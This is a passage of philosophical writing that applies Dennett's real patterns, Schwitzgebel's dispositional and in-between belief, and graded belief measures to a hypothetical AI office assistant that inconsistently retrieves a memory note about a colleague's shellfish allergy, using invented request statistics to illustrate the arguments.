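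One way to send someone a frame is as a "bit map", which lists the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). If the frame has little noise, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody has found that description.

Information theory gives the length of the best description. If a fraction *p* of the dots are exceptions, scattered at random, then recording which ones they are takes on average

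$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per dot. For 900 dots, that comes to about 73 bits at 1% noise, 730 at 25% and 900 at 50%. The description of the bars adds a little to each figure, so at 50% it is slightly longer than the bit map and the pattern fails the test.

How much the noise matters can depend on one's purpose. One person may need to know every exception, another may need to know only that the frame has bars with 25% noise, and a third may ignore the noise and report just the bars. A user of the office assistant could likewise list every request it got wrong, say that it believes Maria is allergic but makes mistakes about a third of the time, or say only that it believes she is allergic.

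### The test applied to the shellfish note

Dennett did not apply his test to software agents, so the following calculation extends it. It uses the invented results from the four kinds of request, with 100 requests of each kind. Suppose two people both have the list of requests, and one wants to tell the other for which of the 400 the assistant acted on the note. Listing a yes or no for each request takes 400 bits.

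The assistant acted on the note in 263 of 400 requests. Recording which requests those were takes H(263/400) ≈ 0.927 bits per request, or 371 bits in total, for someone who knows only this overall rate, and far fewer for someone who knows the rate for each kind of request.

| Request | Acts on the note | Bits for 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the allergy | 98% | 14 |
| Open question about Maria's diet | 90% | 47 |
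| Dinner booking that names her | 60% | 97 |
| Project order without her name | 15% | 61 |
| Total | | 219 |

The rates must also be sent, which takes about 9 bits for one whole number from 0 to 400 and about 27 bits for four whole numbers from 0 to 100. This brings the total to 380 bits with one rate. With four rates it is 246 bits, plus the bits needed to state the rule that sorts requests into the four kinds.

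That rule is worth stating only if it takes less than 134 bits, which is about 16 characters of ordinary computer text at eight bits per character. 400 requests therefore don't quite justify writing it out. But the rule needs stating only once, and with 4,000 requests at the same rates, the saving grows to about 1,490 bits, or 186 characters, which is plenty for a sentence.

Using a single rate amounts to saying that the assistant believes Maria is allergic but often slips up. This description barely passes Dennett's test, because it saves only 20 bits out of 400. Most of the pattern is in the differences between kinds of request. The dinner bookings still have almost no pattern, because a rate of 60% is close to a coin toss.

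The project orders compress well, but the pattern is that the assistant ignores the note. A rate of 85% would have compressed to the same 61 bits. The length of a description therefore shows how regular the assistant's behaviour is, and an interpreter still has to decide whether a believer would behave that way.

### Is the better description still about belief?

We can state the description with four rates from the intentional stance or the design stance. In the first version, the assistant knows about Maria's allergy but seldom thinks of it when arranging food for a group, which is the kind of thing people say about forgetful colleagues. In the second, which doesn't mention belief, the software searches with the words in the request and usually finds the note only if the request contains Maria's name.

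A remark in *Real Patterns* suggests how to choose between them. A restaurant's sign offering free lunch draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What passers-by can understand is the best predictor of the crowd, because changing the sign's meaning matters much more than changing its colour or typeface. Dennett therefore takes the intentional level to be the right one for predicting and explaining the crowd.

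One could test the office assistant the same way. Suppose it correctly answers that Maria is the company's new designer. A user then asks it to arrange a dinner for "our new designer" and, separately, a lunch for ten named people, including Maria. If the assistant is forgetful about groups, it should do well with the dinner and badly with the lunch. If it searches by name, it should do the reverse.

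The evidence favours the design stance for simple retrievers, because their scores fell sharply when Weller and colleagues replaced words in the stored text with synonyms. Agents that search repeatedly in their own words probably depend less on exact wording. Two agents could therefore have the same four rates even though one is a forgetful believer and the other only runs a narrow search procedure.

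Even a much better design-stance description would not show that the belief is unreal. Dennett accepts that predictions from physics are more accurate than those from design, which are more accurate than those from the intentional stance. But the more accurate methods take far more work and are harder to apply to new cases. To predict retrieval by the 2023 scoring rule, an engineer needs the query, the store and the time since each note was last retrieved. That information is also little help in predicting what the assistant will do once it has read the note. To predict that it will warn the restaurant and suggest a different menu, the engineer, like everyone else, has to think about what the assistant is trying to achieve.

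Dennett points out that how much effort to spend on accuracy depends partly on how dangerous the errors are. If the note recorded that Maria prefers an aisle seat, an office manager could predict the assistant's behavior well enough by assuming it knows this. With an allergy, the manager would be wise to learn which requests the assistant gets wrong.

### Two interpreters, two sets of beliefs

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found further order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. Brown might call Jones's pattern an illusion, but Jones can reply that he is getting rich by betting on it.

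Suppose Jones predicts that the office assistant will always act on the note, and Brown predicts the same except for project orders. Jones is right 263 times in 400, and Brown 333 times. They disagree only about the 100 project orders, and Brown predicts 85 of those correctly.

Dennett then has Jones and Brown interpret a person, Ella. Each attributes a set of beliefs and desires to her that predicts her behaviour well, but the two sets differ and sometimes lead them to bet differently. Brown may predict that she will kill herself, and Jones that she won't. If she does, Brown wins an important bet, but Jones may have won others that Brown lost. Each can treat his own losses as noise. If neither can find a pattern in the other's wins that would improve his own interpretation, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs Ella really had.

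The office assistant doesn't meet that condition, because Brown's wins have an obvious pattern. Jones has good reason to copy Brown on project orders, since doing so would improve his predictions. The last section gave evidence that real agents' failures also depend heavily on the cue, so predictions about them can probably be improved in the same way.

Even once they make the same bets, Jones and Brown could still describe the assistant differently. Jones might say that it has believed since March that Maria has the allergy, but often fails to think of it. Brown might say that it has no view about Maria between searches and forms the belief afresh each time it reads the note. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such cases to measuring the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement about Ella, because her interpreters make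 different bets, but it fits two people whose predictions always agree.

One description can still be simpler than the other. For direct questions, Jones attributes one lasting belief to the assistant, whereas Brown says it learns the same fact 98 times. For project orders, Jones needs a special explanation of the 85 failures that Brown can do without. The choice between the two descriptions is therefore easy if an assistant gets only one kind of request and hard if it gets both.

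Dennett allows for hard cases of this sort. When someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving herself, he says, there may be no fact about exactly what she believes, although there are objective facts about why the case is unclear. Schwitzgebel would call some of these cases in-between belief. On Dennett's view, the assistant's behaviour could be definite even though "believes" and "doesn't believe" both summarise it only roughly.

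### How much does compression prove?

In 2026, MIT Press published *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, a book of essays on Dennett's test. Dennett had planned to respond to each chapter but died before he could, according to an interview with one of the editors (University of Arizona, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, 2026).

The most awkward chapter for interpretivists is McAllister (2026), *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, which argues that compression cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any data set is the sum of any pattern one likes and a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the height of the sea, including a bulge at the equator, which they attribute to the earth's rotation, and broad hills and valleys, which they attribute to uneven gravity. Someone studying one of these patterns treats the other as noise.

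Suppose that one pattern has a genuine cause, a second has none, and the first gives the shorter description of the data. McAllister points out that a change in the other causes at work could make the second pattern give the shorter description, even though the cause of the first had not changed.

Something similar can happen to the office assistant. With the even mix of requests, the best single summary of its behavior is that it believes the allergy exists, with 34% noise. In the office that mostly places project orders, the best summary is that it ignores the allergy, with 23% noise. But the assistants and their stores could be identical in both offices, and a belief should not depend on which requests come in.

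McAllister concludes that every pattern in data corresponds to something in the world. That would not help an interpretivist, since the pattern of believing and the pattern of ignoring would both be real. An interpretivist can draw a better reply from another chapter of the book, Wallace's *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (2024). Wallace takes Dennett's beliefs to be patterns in a system's behavioural dispositions, which include what it would do in situations that never arise. The assistant in the second office would still answer 98 of 100 direct questions correctly, however few people ask. When the mix of requests changes, its rate for each kind of request stays the same and only the pooled rate changes.

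Wallace also sets a stricter standard for real patterns than having a description shorter than the bit map. He counts a pattern as real if theories that include it are useful, particularly for explaining and for predicting reliably. Physicists treat the water in a box as a fluid when they study its flow and as a collection of atoms when they study much smaller scales. They don't normally list the fluid and the atoms as separate contents of the box. Wallace is tentative about extending his conclusions from physics to other fields, but the idea suits the office assistant. A manager deciding whether to trust it with Maria's meals can talk about what it believes, and an engineer working out why one lunch went wrong can talk about queries and scores.

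By this standard, the belief about Maria is useful for the first two kinds of request but misleading for project lunches, where anyone who relied on it would usually be wrong. Its overall usefulness depends on what else people ask the assistant to do.

### The charge that interpretivism ascribes too much

Shanahan warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that philosophically loaded words like "believes" add to people's existing tendency to anthropomorphise language models. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), accuses interpretivism itself of encouraging anthropomorphism.

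DeVita argues that an interpretation can account for behaviour and still be inaccurate. Saying that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to find dust could explain its behaviour, but it has no such desire. Words such as "believe" refer to psychological states that depend on the brains of living things, and philosophers don't agree on what those states are. Applying these words to AI systems therefore suggests a similarity that may not exist. People naturally read minds into chatbots using an ability that evolved for understanding other humans, and it may well misfire on machines.

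In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers proposed avoiding this problem with the concept of quasi-belief. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the corresponding belief. This definition is the same as the interpretivist's definition of belief, but it leaves open whether the system really believes anything. In a talk on the paper, Chalmers described the entities people converse with as "quasi-agents" that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

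The term "quasi-belief" is useful for discussing the office assistant with someone who doubts that software can believe anything. But it doesn't settle whether the assistant has a quasi-belief about Maria during the 85 bad lunches. The difficulty about unretrieved notes remains, because an interpreter still has to decide how many failures are compatible with the best interpretation.

DeVita objects that quasi-beliefs produce hollow explanations, which use the language of psychology without its content and may overlook computational states unlike anything in human psychology. His alternative, "cognitive graphs", describes how a system gets from a query, through a base of information, to an output. His "B-state" resembles belief and attaches a degree of certainty between 0 and 1 to the output. But all his examples begin with a query, so they show what happens when someone asks about Maria's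 diet, not what state the assistant is in overnight. Anyone describing the assistant's standing knowledge this way would have to say which queries it could answer, and so would again have to choose which kinds of request count.

The best defence of interpretivism is that it does not attribute beliefs to everything people talk to. Keeling and Street (2026) develop this defence in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* for the characters that language models play in conversation. They argue that such characters plausibly have minds if interpretivism is true, but they don't argue that it is true.

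In one of their examples, Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. They could predict the game by attributing beliefs to the queen and the bard, but they can do just as well by considering each other's beliefs and desires as players, and better when one of them breaks character. An interpretation with two minds is simpler than one with four, so an interpretivist has good reason to deny that the queen has a mind.

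Another example is Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway named Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Physics fully explains what the ball does. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and they separately predicted Wilson's behaviour from its supposed thoughts, they would have no reason to agree. But a chatbot's character replies, so two people who expect it to refuse a request will both find out if they were wrong.

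This reply works well against the vacuum cleaner example, because the design stance easily predicts the machine's movements. It is less decisive against DeVita, who grants that psychological interpretations can predict behaviour but denies that this is enough for belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) answers that objection more directly. It treats the fact that ordinary people attribute mental states to language models as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to attribute states that require little metaphysically, such as beliefs and desires, but it recommends more caution about consciousness. If DeVita is right that belief requires more than the right pattern of behaviour, interpretivism is wrong about people as well as machines.

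If the assistant does have some beliefs, the objection that we ascribe too much applies to the single belief about Maria. The rule Keeling and Street recommend for ascribing minds would then apply to that belief too, so an interpreter should include it only if leaving it out would make the whole interpretation worse. Without it, an interpreter could not explain the assistant's 98 correct answers from the intentional stance, unless the assistant acquired the belief each time it searched.

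That exception matters more for an agent with a store than for a chatbot. Keeling and Street locate a character's mental states in patterns that arise during a conversation and are recorded in its text. Chalmers similarly ties his quasi-agents to the memory threads of conversations. The office assistant heard about the allergy in one conversation and books the dinner in another three months later, and only a note that it may not retrieve connects the two. If the thing to interpret is a single conversation, the assistant believes nothing about Maria until the note appears. If it is the whole agent over several months, an interpreter can credit it with one belief that it has had since March.

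## What does Schwitzgebel's dispositional account say, and what is in-between belief?

On Eric Schwitzgebel's account, the office assistant is somewhere between believing and not believing that Maria is allergic to shellfish. It has many, but not all, of the tendencies people expect from someone who believes this. Once we know which of them it has, there is nothing more to find out about whether it believes this. Dennett allows for unclear cases too, but Schwitzgebel built his account around them because he thinks forgetting, gradual learning and self-deception often produce them.

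### The dispositional stereotype

Schwitzgebel (2002) presents the account in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. Something has a disposition if it will, or probably will, enter a certain state when a certain condition holds. Salt is soluble, for example, because it tends to dissolve in water. A stereotype is a cluster of properties that people are apt to associate with something. Stripes and four legs belong to the stereotype of a tiger, though a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. A dispositional stereotype is a stereotype made up entirely of dispositions.

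Schwitzgebel's main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. The stereotype for this belief has behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal (consciously experienced) parts. The last column of the table applies these categories to a person who believes that Maria is allergic.

| Kind of disposition | Beer in the fridge | Maria's allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Going to the fridge when one wants a beer, offering one to a thirsty guest | Warning the restaurant, leaving shellfish out of an order |
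| Cognitive | Concluding that there is beer in the house | Concluding that an oyster bar is a bad choice for her team |
| Phenomenal | Feeling surprised when the beer is gone | Feeling alarmed at the sight of a prawn on her plate |

Writing out a whole stereotype is impossible and unnecessary. For example, most people have never considered what goes with believing that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, but they could quickly say how someone who believed it would behave.

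On Schwitzgebel's account, to believe something is to match the dispositional stereotype for believing it "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". Someone with every disposition in the stereotype always counts as believing it, and someone with none never does. Between these extremes, the more of the dispositions a person has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that she believes it. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even sincere inner agreement isn't enough, because people sometimes agree with sentences they don't really understand. Some failures to match the stereotype don't count against belief because the circumstances excuse them, as when a host believes he has beer but doesn't mention it because he is stingy.

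Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, compares beliefs to personality traits. To be extraverted is just to enjoy parties, talk a lot, take the lead in groups and so on. Something in an extravert's brain presumably explains these tendencies, but the trait consists of the tendencies themselves. By the same reasoning, the shellfish note partly explains why the assistant tends to warn restaurants, but it is not the assistant's belief about Maria.

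### Three people who are in between

In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Ellen studied Spanish for four years in high school. She readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But she also correctly uses words like "anarquista", which is masculine when the anarchist is a man. She would stop agreeing with the rule if one of these words came to mind, but usually none does.

In Schwitzgebel's example, Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. She usually denies it, sincerely, and over lunch she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs. Yet she is afraid and suspicious when Adam comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and she sees through his excuses. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would take it back. If her belief changes with the situation, Schwitzgebel asks, what does she believe while she is busy with a client's account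 and not thinking about Adam? The same question arises for the office assistant overnight, when nobody is asking it anything.

The third case, from Schwitzgebel's 2000 draft of *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, is his own gradual forgetting of the telephone number of his last apartment in Berkeley. Shortly after moving out, he could recite it easily. Later, recalling it took effort and sometimes failed, and by the time of writing he needed a prompt. He expected that he would eventually only be able to pick it out from a list, and that later he would be unable to do even that.

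On Schwitzgebel's account, we could know everything about Ellen and still be unable to classify her as believing the rule or not believing it, so the difficulty is not that these people's beliefs are hidden from us. The best description of her just lists what she would do in different circumstances.

Philosophers disagree about whether accepting in-between cases gives dispositionalism an advantage over its rivals. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's improvements to older dispositional theories do not succeed. Schwitzgebel himself argues that representationalists and interpretivists can also accept in-between cases, since a state can play only part of a belief's causal role, and behaviour can fit an interpretation only partly.

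### Why in-between belief is not middling confidence

Moderate confidence, perhaps 0.6 on a scale from 0 (certain that it's false) to 1 (certain that it's true), doesn't describe Ellen and Geraldine well, because a person with modest confidence hesitates, qualifies what she says and checks. A host who only suspects that there is beer in the fridge, for example, says "let me check". Geraldine, by contrast, is quite confident in some situations that Adam doesn't smoke and quite confident in others that he does. Similarly, someone half-forgetting a telephone number may be sure of it after one prompt and have no idea after another.

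The assistant's project orders don't look like the result of low confidence either. Suppose that serving Maria shellfish would be *r* times as bad as needlessly leaving it off the menu. If the assistant's confidence that she is allergic is *p*, it does better on average to leave shellfish off whenever

$$p\,r > 1-p, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

If *r* is 19, the threshold is 5%, and for a severe allergy *r* should be much higher. An assistant that was 15% confident that Maria is allergic would therefore leave shellfish out of all 100 project orders, while one that was certain she isn't would never leave it out for her sake. A steady level of confidence could produce 15 in 100 only if it was very close to the threshold, and then it would not explain why the assistant says without hesitation, 98 times in 100, that Maria is allergic.

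A single degree of belief does describe some language model behavior well. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case. In some they asked how likely something was, and in others they asked for a decision, for example by offering a bet or stating how bad each kind of mistake would be.

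Smolin and Wilder then inferred one number per case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two numbers per case brought no detectable improvement.

However, each prompt contained all the evidence about the case, so the models never had to find any of it. One degree of belief might describe the office assistant equally well once the shellfish note is in its context window, but it cannot also describe whether the assistant retrieves the note.

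### The shellfish note as a half-forgotten fact

Among Schwitzgebel's examples, the telephone number looks most like the note, because recall depends on the prompt in both cases. The assistant does worse as requests contain fewer cues, from direct questions about the allergy to project orders that don't name Maria.

In a similar case, Schwitzgebel says that he would recognise the last names of many people he knew in college but could not come up with them unaided. Someone in this position can correctly answer "Is her name Novak?" but not "What is her name?", and may not act on the fact without a cue. Psychologists call the first ability recognition and the second recall. Schwitzgebel thinks this distinction is a rather crude way to divide up a complicated gradation.

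The assistant does well on the open question, where Schwitzgebel would get stuck, but fails when the fact is relevant to a task that does not mention it. Someone who can't remember a telephone number usually realises that there is a number to remember and looks it up, whereas the assistant orders prawns without registering that anything is missing.

In that respect it is closer to Ben, the forgetful driver in Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. Ben reads an email saying the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and immediately realises he will need another route. The next morning he drives to the bridge anyway. He remembers the email when he sees the bridge, but does the same thing the following day. He also forgets to allow extra time, and asks his spouse to pick up the dry cleaning although his new route goes past the shop.

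The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman holds that people like Ben do believe what they have read, partly because it would be silly to call them ignorant or argue with them. The same is true of the assistant. A user who catches it ordering prawns only needs to remind it that Maria is allergic, not prove it. Schwitzgebel replies that other natural reactions support the opposite view. For example, Ben can fairly criticise himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was open. Only some of the reactions appropriate to each belief are justified in Ben's case, so Schwitzgebel classes him as in between.

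Schwitzgebel says that a mixed set of dispositions seems less puzzling when it follows a familiar pattern. Forgetting things while ordering for a group is a very familiar one. An agent with a simple retriever can lose track of a fact because the request used the word "spectacles" and the note used "glasses". That pattern is unfamiliar, so people will probably find such an agent harder to describe than one that searches repeatedly in its own words, even if both succeed equally often.

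### When is it right to say that the agent knows?

The "appropriate" degree of match depends on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or American natives. It is fine to say she believes that the Pilgrims landed there in 1620 if we are wondering how she will do on a quiz about dates, but not if we want to know what she understands about American history.

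He makes the same point about a computer that is stable except just after a print job. Its owner can call it stable when his son wants to play games on a plane, and unstable when a friend wants to print her dissertation.

Similarly, suppose that someone in personnel is checking whether the office assistant still needs to be told about Maria's allergy. "It knows" is a good answer. But someone deciding whether to let it order Friday's project lunch unsupervised needs to hear that it doesn't know, or at least that it can't be relied on to remember. A careful speaker with time for a longer answer would say that it knows about the allergy when asked about Maria but often forgets when it orders for a group.

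Schwitzgebel says explicitly that the speaker's purpose changes only the best short description of the child's state of mind, not the state itself. So the two offices with different mixes of requests pose no problem for him either, because people in the office that mostly places project orders just have more reason to care about the missing dispositions.

It may also matter whether we say the assistant "knows" or "believes". Schwitzgebel distinguishes tendencies from capacities and suggests that knowledge may be more a matter of capacities. A person can have the capacity to smooth over marital tensions without any tendency to do it. The assistant has the capacity to use the note, so someone who watched it order prawns for Maria might still accept "it knows about the allergy" but hesitate to say "it believes that Maria is allergic".

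Schwitzgebel's more recent paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, applies this way of talking to a robot that assists a nurse. People will find it useful to say that the robot knows where a patient's pills are if it rolls straight to the right drawer, and that it doesn't know if it has to search the room. If someone secretly moves the pills, people will explain why the robot goes to the old drawer by saying it thinks the pills are still there. The office assistant also has to search, but only its own store, and this takes a few seconds. To a user it looks like the robot that goes straight to the drawer, until it retrieves the wrong information.

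### Two notes that disagree

Suppose that in May the assistant also saved the note "Project team has no allergies, everyone eats seafood" from a message whose sender had forgotten about Maria. Requests that name Maria retrieve the March note, and requests about project lunches retrieve the May note. The assistant therefore says that Maria is severely allergic when asked about her, but that nobody has any allergies when asked about the team, which includes her.

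When the assistant had one note, it ordered prawns because it had found nothing about an allergy. Now it has a reason for ordering them and would give that reason if challenged. This case is more like Geraldine's than like forgetting.

Schwitzgebel considers four other ways to describe people whose words and actions conflict, and each has a counterpart in the assistant's case. One, held by Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler, is to go by what the person sincerely endorses on reflection and treat the rest as habit. This suits people whose considered judgement conflicts with their automatic reactions, but the assistant has no such division. It stated both the allergy and the absence of allergies clearly, and consulted a written record each time.

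On David Hunter's view, what someone believes depends instead on their everyday conduct. Whether the assistant has the belief would then depend on whether its everyday work is mostly project lunches or bookings for Maria, and so again on who happens to be asking.

According to Darrell Rowbottom, a person in this position may shift between believing one thing and believing the other. There is some evidence that language models shift like this within a single case. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same question several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Schwitzgebel objects that Rowbottom's view leaves us with nothing to say about the person's overall attitude when they aren't thinking about the subject. The assistant, for example, will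 start work tomorrow with both notes in its store, and someone may reasonably want to know tonight how far to trust it with Maria's food.

Finally, on Schwitzgebel's account nobody can fully believe a flat contradiction, so the assistant cannot fully believe both that Maria is allergic to shellfish and that she isn't. To match one stereotype well, it would have to avoid shellfish in nearly every order that includes her, and to match the other it would have to feel free to order it. Attributing both beliefs is more tempting for an agent than for a person, because anyone can open the agent's store and see two sentences that cannot both be true. Schwitzgebel accepts that different parts of a mind might contain contradictory representations, but he denies that a representation in one part is enough for belief.

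If the assistant retrieves both notes together, notices the conflict and asks Maria, it is more like Ellen, who gives up her rule as soon as someone reminds her of "anarquista". Schwitzgebel calls this unreflective inconsistency and thinks a little reflection would resolve it. An assistant that follows whichever note is higher on the list has no such tendency to resolve the inconsistency, and is further from believing either note.

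### Belief* and its five conditions

Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree for a long time about whether any AI system is conscious. He introduces belief*, which is belief without any commitment to consciousness, so that they can talk about such systems in the meantime. Belief* requires only the right behavioural dispositions and the cognitive dispositions that one can explain in terms of behaviour.

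He gives five conditions for a language model to believe* something. The table applies them to the whole office assistant and its original note, leaving out the conflicting note from May.

| Condition | The shellfish note |
|---|---|
| The system consistently says it when asked directly | Met (98 of 100) |
| It frequently says it, or things that fit with it, when it is relevant to something else | Met for open questions about diet (90), doubtful for dinner bookings (60), not met for project orders (15) |
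| It rarely denies it or claims not to know, and rarely denies what obviously follows from it | Depends on what it writes when it misses the note |
| It commonly draws important conclusions from it together with its other beliefs* | Not met for project orders |
| These dispositions are fairly stable unless there is new evidence against it | Depends on the retriever |

The third condition is odd to apply, because whether the same search failures break it depends on the caterer's form. Ordering prawns does not amount to denying that anyone is allergic. But if the form has a box for allergies and the assistant types "none", it has denied that anyone is, and it would do so in most of its project orders.

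The fourth condition also depends on a second belief*, because the lunch must be free of shellfish only if Maria is on the project as well as allergic. If the assistant doesn't believe* that she is on the project, its failure to draw the conclusion doesn't count against its belief* about the allergy. So before treating a lunch with shellfish as evidence that the assistant doesn't believe* the note about her allergy, one would have to apply all five conditions to the list of members.

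The design of the memory matters most for the fifth condition. Under the 2023 scoring rule, the assistant's readiness to warn a restaurant could fade over the summer even though nobody had said anything new about Maria. An agent that searches a plain log for the word "allergic" would still find the line a year later.

Schwitzgebel sets no fixed threshold for belief*. He says an attribution of belief* only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand, so a system can be in between believing* and not believing*, just as Ellen is in between believing and not believing. The note meets the conditions well enough if the purpose is to get answers about Maria, but poorly if the purpose is to get lunch.

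### The models of early 2025 and later ones

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet the five conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes told him that waffles were better than eggs, sometimes the opposite, and sometimes that it had no preference. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, giving it the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He did not think these models had beliefs* about such things. For widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, he found their answers very stable and thought belief* was probably the right word.

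Much more capable models have since replaced both of these, and the kind of inconsistency that bothered him has become less common. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision as a probability threshold, a set of costs and a bet, which should all lead to the same choice. Small models such as Gemma 3 4B often behaved differently depending on the presentation, and tended to be more reluctant when it was a bet. These differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra. But these were single decisions with all the evidence supplied, so the results are evidence of how stable a model's answers are, and tell us very little about whether an agent would think of a fact at the right moment.

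Schwitzgebel was also testing what models had absorbed in training, which causes different problems from a store. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be both right and wrong about the periodic table within one reply. A saved note has the same content every time the agent opens it, so moving a fact from the model's parameters into a store could make the agent's answers about it steadier. It could also make those answers depend more on how somebody phrases the request.

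### Do beliefs need conscious experience?

On Schwitzgebel's full view, a system with no conscious experience is at best an in-between believer, however well it behaves. The stereotype for believing that Maria is allergic includes being disposed to feel alarmed when a waiter brings her prawns and to say to oneself that she can't eat there. A system that experiences nothing lacks all of these experiential dispositions, which are a large and important part of the stereotype. It can still match the rest perfectly, and so believe* without qualification.

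This makes the assistant in between for two unrelated reasons. If it isn't conscious, it is an in-between believer about everything, including facts it always uses, and fixing the retriever would not change that. If it were conscious but kept its present rates, it would still be in between about Maria's allergy, for the same reasons that Ben is in between about the bridge.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires phenomenal dispositions. They distinguish wide dispositionalism, which counts phenomenal dispositions as well as behavioural and cognitive ones, from narrow dispositionalism, which leaves the phenomenal ones out. As far as they know, Schwitzgebel has not argued that the wide version explains more than the narrow one. The standard objections to dispositional theories target versions that mention only behaviour, and adding cognitive dispositions may be enough to answer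 these objections.

Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper discusses the philosopher Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", imaginary creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but are built so that they can't act on them. Schwitzgebel counts them as believers because they still have the right experiences and thoughts. A narrow dispositionalist could also count them as believers because they still draw conclusions about the weather, without appealing to their experiences.

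Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also imagine that an advanced alien species contacts us. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while being unsure whether their minds were of a kind that produces consciousness. If so, consciousness can't be part of what we attribute to them when we say they have beliefs. A defender of the wide view could reply that we would be assuming the aliens were conscious, as we do with each other, and would withdraw part of that attribution if we learned they weren't.

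In the superficialism paper, Schwitzgebel gives a practical reason for the wide view. People want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees partly to predict what she will wear and buy, but also because they care what she silently feels about someone else's pair. A notion of belief that left out such feelings would miss some of what interests us. He adds that he has no strong objection to defending a purely behavioural notion on practical grounds, since we often care much more about behaviour.

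For the office assistant, the practical argument favours the narrow view. Maria wants to know whether the assistant will order her something that could put her in hospital, and what it feels, if anything, makes no difference to that. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will tire of pronouncing the asterisk and simply say that such systems believe things.

But the narrow view does not make the note a clear case of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing were true. An assistant that wants its lunches to be safe, and orders prawns for Maria's team, is not acting that way. They say that a sentence in an agent's memory comes with the right dispositions to count as a belief, but whether it has them depends on how often the agent finds the sentence.

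### Graded belief for language models

Schwitzgebel points out that belief talk is useful because people with some of the dispositions in a stereotype usually have most of the others. If cases like Ellen's and Geraldine's were the norm, the stereotypes would have little purpose. Such cases may well be the norm for agents with large stores, judging by how much worse they did in memory tests when they had to notice that a fact applied. If such an agent answers questions about Maria correctly, we can infer less about its lunch orders than we could about those of a colleague who did the same.

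Several recent proposals replace the yes-or-no question about AI belief with a graded one. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) ranks whole systems built on language models from simple to sophisticated, and holds that it becomes more appropriate to talk of belief without caveats as the systems become more sophisticated. The office assistant would presumably rank above a plain chatbot, since it books restaurants as well as talking about them. But its rank would be the same for all its beliefs, whether or not it can find the relevant notes.

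*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) comes closer to Schwitzgebel by grading individual states along several dimensions. These could include how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other beliefs in reasoning, and how much emotion it carries. The paper takes the idea from Andy Egan's work on delusions. Patients with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't fit the consequences into their wider picture of the world, for instance by explaining who did it or why. Egan suggests that such states are halfway between belief and imagination.

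The shellfish note would get a mixed score. It responds well to evidence, because one message from Maria can change it. It combines poorly with other information, because the agent often fails to use it when planning a project lunch, and it may carry no emotion. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* mentions that a model's beliefs about its users often last only for one context window, or within one user's account. Any list of dimensions for agents would also need to include how many kinds of request lead the agent to use a belief, which is separate from how long the belief lasts.

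The two approaches also use their scores for different purposes. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets consciousness aside and looks for something that human beliefs and the states of language models have in common, just as biologists can study vision in general even though insects and vertebrates detect light by different mechanisms. Schwitzgebel compares every case with the ordinary human stereotype, which includes feelings. A system could have a great deal in common with human believers on the first approach and still be only an in-between case of belief on the second.

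Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, have put numbers on one dimension. A model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief *P* as the share of the other statements the model does not reject that leave *P* above a threshold *t* when the model takes them as given:

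$$\gamma(P)=\frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ with } \Pr(P\mid x)>t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

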